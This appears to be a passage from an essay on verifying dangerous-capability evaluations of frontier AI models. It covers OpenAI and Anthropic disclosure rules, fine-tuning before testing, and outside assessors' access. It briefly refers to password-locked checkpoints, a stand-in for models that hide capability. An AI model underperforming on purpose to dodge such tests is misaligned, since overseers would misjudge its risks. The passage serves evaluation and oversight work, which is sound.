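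OpenAI's 2025 framework covers a small update to a model if the update brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. A company can only discover such an increase by testing the updated model, so a case like o1 could arise again. A fixed set of quick tests before every release would catch large changes, and the company could reserve the expensive tests with human experts for updates that raise scores on the quick tests.

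### What outsiders cannot check

Developers generally don't publish the details an outsider needs to judge a low score: what they tuned the model on, how much they tuned it and how far the score rose as a result. Outsiders need the tuning data to tell whether the demonstrations were too weak or contained refusals, and the tuning budget to tell whether the score had stopped rising. The raw and tuned scores would at least show whether tuning had changed anything, and a later score from the finished model would allow a rough estimate of the recovery fraction.

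Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Demonstrations for a test of hazardous chemistry could help an attacker, and details of training methods are valuable to competitors. Anthropic allows itself to remove both kinds of information from its public Risk Reports, but it must say where it has done so. That rule covers only removed passages, so it does not require a notice when the original report never discussed tuning.

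A developer could publish the number of tuning examples, the refusal rate on the test, and the scores before and after tuning. It could also report whether the same procedure unlocked a password-locked copy of the checkpoint on a harmless task. These details would reveal very little, and no dangerous data.

Independent reviewers could examine the rest in private. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model capable enough to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests a review. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, so they could ask how Anthropic tuned a model before testing it.

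OpenAI has given outsiders more direct access. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, 2026, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi. Depending on the assessment, these organizations can see model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, and can talk to the responsible researchers. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

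OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish findings based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the findings or Apollo can establish them independently. Apollo may explain how these restrictions affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the program and the choice of assessors, but objects that the program falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

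An assessor with access to checkpoints and data could repeat OpenAI's tuning, try a larger budget or better demonstrations, and see whether the score rises. But the first assessments focus on whether models are aligned during training and internal use and whether OpenAI's safeguards work, so OpenAI's capability scores may still go without an independent check.
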